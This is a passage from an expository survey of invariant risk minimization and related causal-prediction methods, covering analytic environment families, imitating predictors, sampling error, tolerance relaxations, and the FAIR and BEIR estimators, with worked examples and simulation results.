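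- In the remaining example, X₂ is an effect of Y that follows the same equation in the first two environments. The exact objective uses it, which halves the risk from 0.01 to 0.005. In the third environment X₂ also depends on X₁, and the predictor's risk jumps to about 6.3.

The third environment changes the predictor only in the last case, because that is the only case in which X₂ is an effect of Y that had looked stable. An additional environment helps if it disturbs the mechanism behind such an effect, and someone who knows which mechanisms are likely to change can choose an environment where they do.

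Even when two environments determine the answer, finding it may be computationally hard. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with one stable direction and as few as two environments, in which an exhaustive search finds that direction from a moderate number of samples. If a certain sparse-recovery problem is as hard as they assume, no polynomial-time algorithm can do the same.

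## Nonlinear representations, classification and finite data

In the linear results, each environment contributes an equation, and enough equations leave only the stable predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each environment would likewise remove a degree of freedom when Φ is nonlinear, but they could not formulate a nonlinear version of linear general position or prove that it holds almost everywhere. They left the problem to future work. One positive and one negative result have appeared since, and they differ in how strictly the constraint must hold.

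### Environments that vary analytically

Kamath and colleagues consider a family of environments with one distribution for each value of a parameter θ, such as the error rate of X₂ in the two-bit example. The inputs and labels take finitely many values, and each probability is an analytic function of θ, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Their Proposition 8 states that for almost every pair of parameter values, any predictor that is invariant across those two environments is invariant across the whole family. The proof has four steps:

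1. As in the two-bit example, only the way Φ groups the inputs matters. With k possible inputs, there are 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty groups.
2. The average label in each group is a ratio of two analytic functions of θ.
3. Suppose this average changes somewhere in the family. The pairs (θ₁, θ₂) at which it coincides are then the zeros of an analytic function that is not zero everywhere, and such zeros have measure zero.
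4. Finitely many sets of measure zero still have measure zero together. Almost every pair therefore reveals every group whose average changes.

Exceptional pairs of environments exist. For instance, if an average depends on θ only through θ², it has the same value in the environments θ = 0.1 and θ = −0.1.

Kamath and colleagues used a computer to check all 511 groups of the nine inputs in their example with two competing invariant predictors, 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂. The average label is constant in 37 groups, and it differs from zero in only six of those.

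If a family of environments is continuous but not analytic, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments can still fail in others. In their Proposition 7, θ runs from 0 to 1, and the training environments are all those with θ below ¼. In these environments, X₁ has a constant error rate of 10%, while X₂'s error rate rises from 0 to 30%. Beyond θ = ¼, X₂'s error rate stays at 30% and X₁'s rises, approaching 100%. The predictor 0.8·X₁ is invariant across the infinitely many training environments, with a loss of 0.18 in each, but its loss is 1.43 at θ = 0.9. In an analytic family, X₁'s error rate could not stay constant and then rise, because the family's behavior on a small interval determines its behavior everywhere else. However, data from the training environments cannot show whether a family is analytic.

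Step 4 also requires a finite number of groups. For infinite input spaces, Kamath and colleagues prove the result only when the set of training parameters has positive measure, which requires infinitely many environments. They do not know whether finitely many are enough. Linear classifiers need the same condition even when the inputs are finite, because there are infinitely many predictors to rule out.

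### A predictor that imitates the stable one

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* shows how little protection a nearly satisfied constraint can give. The setting is its Gaussian classification model, except that X may now be any injective function of the stable features Z₁ and the q environment-dependent features Z₂. In the simplified version of its Theorem 6.1, the features in Z₂ have variance 1. The construction works as follows:

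1. Draw a ball around each class mean of Z₂ in each training environment. A Gaussian point in q dimensions usually lies about √q from its mean, so a radius of √(aq), with a somewhat above 1, captures nearly all the training examples.
2. Inside the balls, let Φ output Z₁ and replace Z₂ with zeros.
3. Outside the balls, let Φ output both Z₁ and Z₂.
4. Use the ERM classifier's weights on these features.

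The resulting predictor matches the stable predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside them. For a between 1 and 2, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most exp(−q(a − 1)²/8). With q = 100 and a = 2, this bound is about four in a million. The penalty is a squared gradient, as in IRMv1, and is proportional to the square of this share times a factor that depends on q and the class means.

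With these values and five training environments, the theorem implies that more than 99.9% of a new environment's examples lie outside the balls if its class means are at least 44 units from all the training means. The predictor then behaves like ERM. It misclassifies over 97% of examples if the relation between Z₂ and the label also reverses strongly enough and the ERM classifier was reasonably predictive in every training environment.

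This predictor is not feasible under the exact objective. Gaussian features can take any value, so every training environment has a few examples outside the balls. The ERM weights used there are a compromise between environments, so the gradient is tiny but not zero. With a finite penalty weight, however, this predictor can achieve a lower objective than the invariant predictor it imitates. When ERM predicts the examples outside the balls better, the reduction in risk is proportional to their share of the data, while the penalty is proportional to the square of that share. For any fixed weight, the reduction in risk therefore exceeds the weighted penalty once q is large enough.

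The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. Still, the construction limits what one can conclude from the analytic result. Two environments may be enough in principle to expose every harmful group of inputs, but the differences can be far too small to detect. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* estimates that distinguishing the stable predictor from its imitation would take a number of samples exponential in q.

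### When the stable features determine the label

In classification, the invariance constraint can be too weak even when it is satisfied exactly. If the stable features determine the label, as an animal's shape determines whether it is a cow, the problem is one of covariate shift, and the constraint allows a representation that keeps the full input.

For example, let Z₁ be 1 or −1 with equal probability and let Y = Z₁. Z₂ is also 1 or −1, and equals Y 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. The feature Z₁ + ½Z₂ has the same sign as Y in both environments, so it is feasible, and a classifier that predicts its sign makes no training errors. Neither the constraint nor the risk favors Z₁ over this feature. If Z₂ is later set to 3, the feature is always positive, and the classifier predicts 1 for every example.

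*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck*, whose regression theorem came up earlier, analyzes this problem in a linear model. A hyperplane in the space of the stable features separates the two classes, and random noise may flip a fixed share of the labels. Two overlap conditions matter:

- The stable features take only values in new environments that also occur in training. Without this condition, no algorithm can guarantee success when there is a gap between the classes, because many hyperplanes separate the training data equally well and disagree elsewhere. Linear regression does not have this problem, since the training data can determine the slope.
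- The environment-dependent features also stay within their training values. If both conditions hold, ERM and IRM succeed. In the example above, the classifier based on Z₁ + ½Z₂ remains correct as long as Z₂ is 1 or −1, however its correlation with Y changes.

For cases where only the first condition holds, the paper adds a criterion based on the information bottleneck principle, which favors representations that retain little information. Among the feasible representations with the lowest training risk, the criterion selects the one with the lowest entropy. Z₁ has an entropy of 1 bit, while Z₁ + ½Z₂ has 1.72 bits in one training environment and 1.47 in the other, so the criterion selects Z₁. The paper proves that this works if Z₂ is a linear function of Z₁ plus independent continuous noise in training. The criterion cannot replace the invariance constraint in the running example, because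 using X₂ lowers the training risk, which the criterion minimizes before entropy.

### Exact equality and sampling error

With finite data, estimated averages from two environments almost never coincide, even if the true averages do. Kamath and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three two-bit environments whose error rates they change by at most 0.005:

| Error rate of X₁ | After the change | Error rate of X₂ | After the change | Average label given X₁ = 1, after the change |
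|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.255 | 0.2 | 0.195 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.251 | 0.3 | 0.302 | 0.498 |

An error rate of 25% estimated from 7,500 examples has a standard error of 0.005, so samples of that size would produce similar discrepancies. IRM with a linear classifier finds the predictor 0.5·X₁ with the original error rates, but returns the zero predictor after the change. An unrestricted classifier does no better. The last column shows that Φ = X₁ is no longer feasible, while the representations that lead to the prediction 0 remain feasible by symmetry.

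IRMv1 is less sensitive to the change. Kamath and colleagues find that small penalty weights give similar results before and after it, but that increasing the weight past some point abruptly produces the zero predictor. Among predictors that use only X₁, this happens at a weight of about 7,400. Raising the weight gradually as the sample grows might avoid the problem, but they know of no principled way to choose the weight.

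### Allowing a tolerance

Kamath and colleagues suggest relaxing the constraint so that the risk of w need only be within ε of the lowest possible risk on Φ in each environment. This works well in the altered two-bit environments, where an ε of 0.00005 makes 0.5·X₁ feasible again and any ε below about 0.0026 still excludes every predictor with a clearly lower training risk. Above that, a predictor close to 0.42(X₁ + X₂), which relies equally on both features, becomes feasible.

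The running example has no such safe range, because a linear representation can include X₂ in any proportion. The weight on X₂ shrinks only with the fourth root of the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Largest weight on X₂ |
|---|---|
| 0.0034 | 0.94 |
| 0.00005 | 0.3 |
| 0.0000007 | 0.1 |

With n examples, sampling error in the slope on X₁ raises the X₁ predictor's apparent excess risk to about σ²/n. Using the smallest tolerance in the table without rejecting X₁ would require tens of millions of examples per environment.

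Ahuja and colleagues obtain better rates in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* by extending their approximate version of Theorem 9, with its quantitative form of linear general position, to finite data. They allow a slack ε in the average squared gradient. The data are bounded, and the learner chooses from a finite set H of linear predictors that includes v\*. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between the learned predictor and v\* is at most ε if the number of examples exceeds

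(16L⁴/ε²) · log(2|H|/δ),

where L bounds the gradient of the loss on any example. (The current version of the paper corrects an error in the original proof.) Because the distance is √ε, halving it takes 16 times as many examples. Their bound for ERM under covariate shift scales in the same way, so on this measure the constraint does not slow learning down.

The assumption about the environments is essential. In the running example, which violates it, the squared distance between X₁ and the predictor with a weight of 0.1 on X₂ is about 200 times the slack. The assumption also requires many environments. For polynomial models of degree p with d inputs, the required number grows as dᵖ, so going from linear to cubic models with 20 inputs multiplies it by about 400.

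Without assumptions about how the data arise, Ahuja and colleagues can still bound the number of examples needed to find a nearly optimal solution of the relaxed problem. The bound depends on how close any candidate's penalty comes to the slack. If a candidate's penalty almost equals the slack, a small sampling error can put it on the wrong side, and the bound becomes very large.

Ahuja and colleagues ran experiments with between 1,000 and 60,000 images. In a variant of Colored MNIST where a confounder links color to the label, ERM misclassified about 70% of test images and IRM about 45%, which is only slightly better than guessing. They suggest that correlations due to confounders may take more data to remove.

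### An adversarial estimator

Kamath and colleagues described a practical version of the relaxed constraint as an open challenge. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, provide one for representations that select variables. Their estimator, FAIR, trains a predictor g against one adversary fₑ per environment, and each adversary sees only the variables that g uses. The adversaries maximize

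E[(Y − g(X))fₑ(X) − ½fₑ(X)²],

and FAIR adds the sum of these maxima, multiplied by a weight γ, to the risk. If fₑ can be any function of the selected variables, its best choice is the difference between the conditional expectation of Y in environment e and g. The maximum is then half the mean square of that difference, which is half of g's excess risk over the best classifier on the same variables. FAIR therefore penalizes violations of IRM's own condition directly, without restricting the classifier to be linear.

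The main theorem requires that some set S\* of variables give the same conditional expectation of Y in every environment. Also, whenever adding a set of variables to S\* would change the pooled regression, the conditional expectation of Y given that added set alone must differ between at least two environments. Two environments can be enough. With a large enough γ and enough data, FAIR then excludes all the harmful variables and estimates the invariant predictor about as accurately as a regression on S\* would if S\* were known in advance.

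A finite γ is enough because there are finitely many sets of variables, so the smallest violation among the harmful sets is greater than zero. But that violation can be very small, and γ must then be large. In the running example, the linear version of the theorem requires a γ of about 30,000, while Gu and colleagues recommend a value such as 36. At 36, the penalty on the ERM predictor would be only about 0.12, while that predictor lowers the average squared error by 14, so minimizing the objective would select X₂.

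Gu and colleagues also describe S\* when the data come from a structural model without hidden common causes and the environments intervene on only some inputs. Apart from degenerate cases, S\* consists of the parents of Y, the children of Y that the interventions do not affect, and the other parents of those children. This agrees with the running example, where the exact objective selects both variables if only X₁ changes.

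In simulations with 70 variables and two environments, the squared error of the coefficients from pooled least squares stayed at about 1.5 regardless of the amount of data. FAIR's error fell to about 0.01 with 1,000 examples per environment. After a final regression on the selected variables, its accuracy with 5,000 examples was close to that of a regression on the true causes. The noise in Y differed between the two environments, which violates ICP's assumption. In a comparison with 15 variables that included IRM and ICP, FAIR and a related linear method were the only invariance methods whose estimates converged to the true coefficients.

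Gu and colleagues also tested FAIR on a physical device, a tunnel in which light passes through two rotating polarizers. The target was an infrared sensor reading, and five of the 11 candidate variables were its direct causes: three light intensities and the two polarizer angles. With 1,000 examples from each of two environments, FAIR with neural networks generally recovered all five, while a nonlinear version of ICP selected no variables. The linear version of FAIR missed the angles, whose effect follows a squared cosine. When the experimenters strongly intervened on other sensors, the neural version predicted almost as well as a network given the true causes, with an R² of about 0.91. This is good evidence for the method when the measured variables are meaningful, but it doesn't extend to images, where no subset of the pixels isolates an object's shape.

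### A Bayesian estimator

Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, also model the unstable variables. In their method, BEIR, each input either has a single coefficient in the equation for Y, shared by all environments, or depends on Y through a separate coefficient in each environment. The posterior distribution assigns a probability to each possibility.

The paper proves that the posterior probability of the true set approaches 1 as the sample grows, but its assumptions are much stronger than IRM's. All relationships are linear and Gaussian, the inputs that cause Y are independent of one another, and the noise in Y has the same variance in every environment, a condition the running example violates. The proof also requires that each unstable input depend more strongly on Y than on the causes of Y.

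In return, BEIR can sometimes reject a variable that is an effect of Y even if it looks stable. In one simulation with two or three causes, it could find them with enough data even when the environments were identical, because the information came from the assumed model rather than from invariance.

Another simulation had two causes and eight effects of Y, plus four irrelevant inputs, with 50 examples per environment. The table shows how often each method found exactly the two causes. BEIR includes a final step that removes irrelevant inputs. The second row shows the earlier Bayesian method by Wu and colleagues.

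| Method | 2 environments | 4 environments | 6 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEIR | 35% | 90% | 95% |
| Wu and colleagues | 3% | 17% | 40% |
| Pooled Bayesian regression | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These data follow the kind of model BEIR assumes, so the comparison favors it. Results on real data were weaker. Zhang and colleagues applied BEIR to measurements of 11 signaling molecules in human immune cells under 14 experimental conditions, and compared the selected inputs with a consensus network from biology. For the eight targets they report, between 20% and 82% of the selected inputs were causes according to that network, and BEIR found between 39% and 81% of the known causes. For five of the eight, a competing method predicted the held-out condition more accurately, although it usually found few or none of the causes. Finding more of the causes did not guarantee better predictions under the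 changes tested in these experiments.

### The cost of the search

Even with unlimited data, finding the invariant set can take too much computation. With 70 variables, there are about 10²¹ subsets to check. FAIR avoids checking them all by replacing each yes-or-no choice about including a variable with a continuous value and using gradient descent. But its statistical guarantee applies to the exact solution of the optimization problem, which gradient descent may not find. Gu and colleagues describe the training as highly unstable.

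The hardness result in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* indicates that some such compromise is unavoidable in the worst case. Even deciding whether a nontrivial invariant solution exists across two environments is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every dataset unless P = NP. Ordinary least squares, by contrast, runs in polynomial time.

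The same paper therefore proposes an estimator that is efficient in computation and data under additional conditions. It minimizes the worst-case risk over an ellipsoid of possible changes that is wider in directions that appear unstable. A single parameter moves the solution gradually from the most predictive rule to the causal one, so a user can give up some stability for accuracy without deciding whether each variable is exactly invariant.
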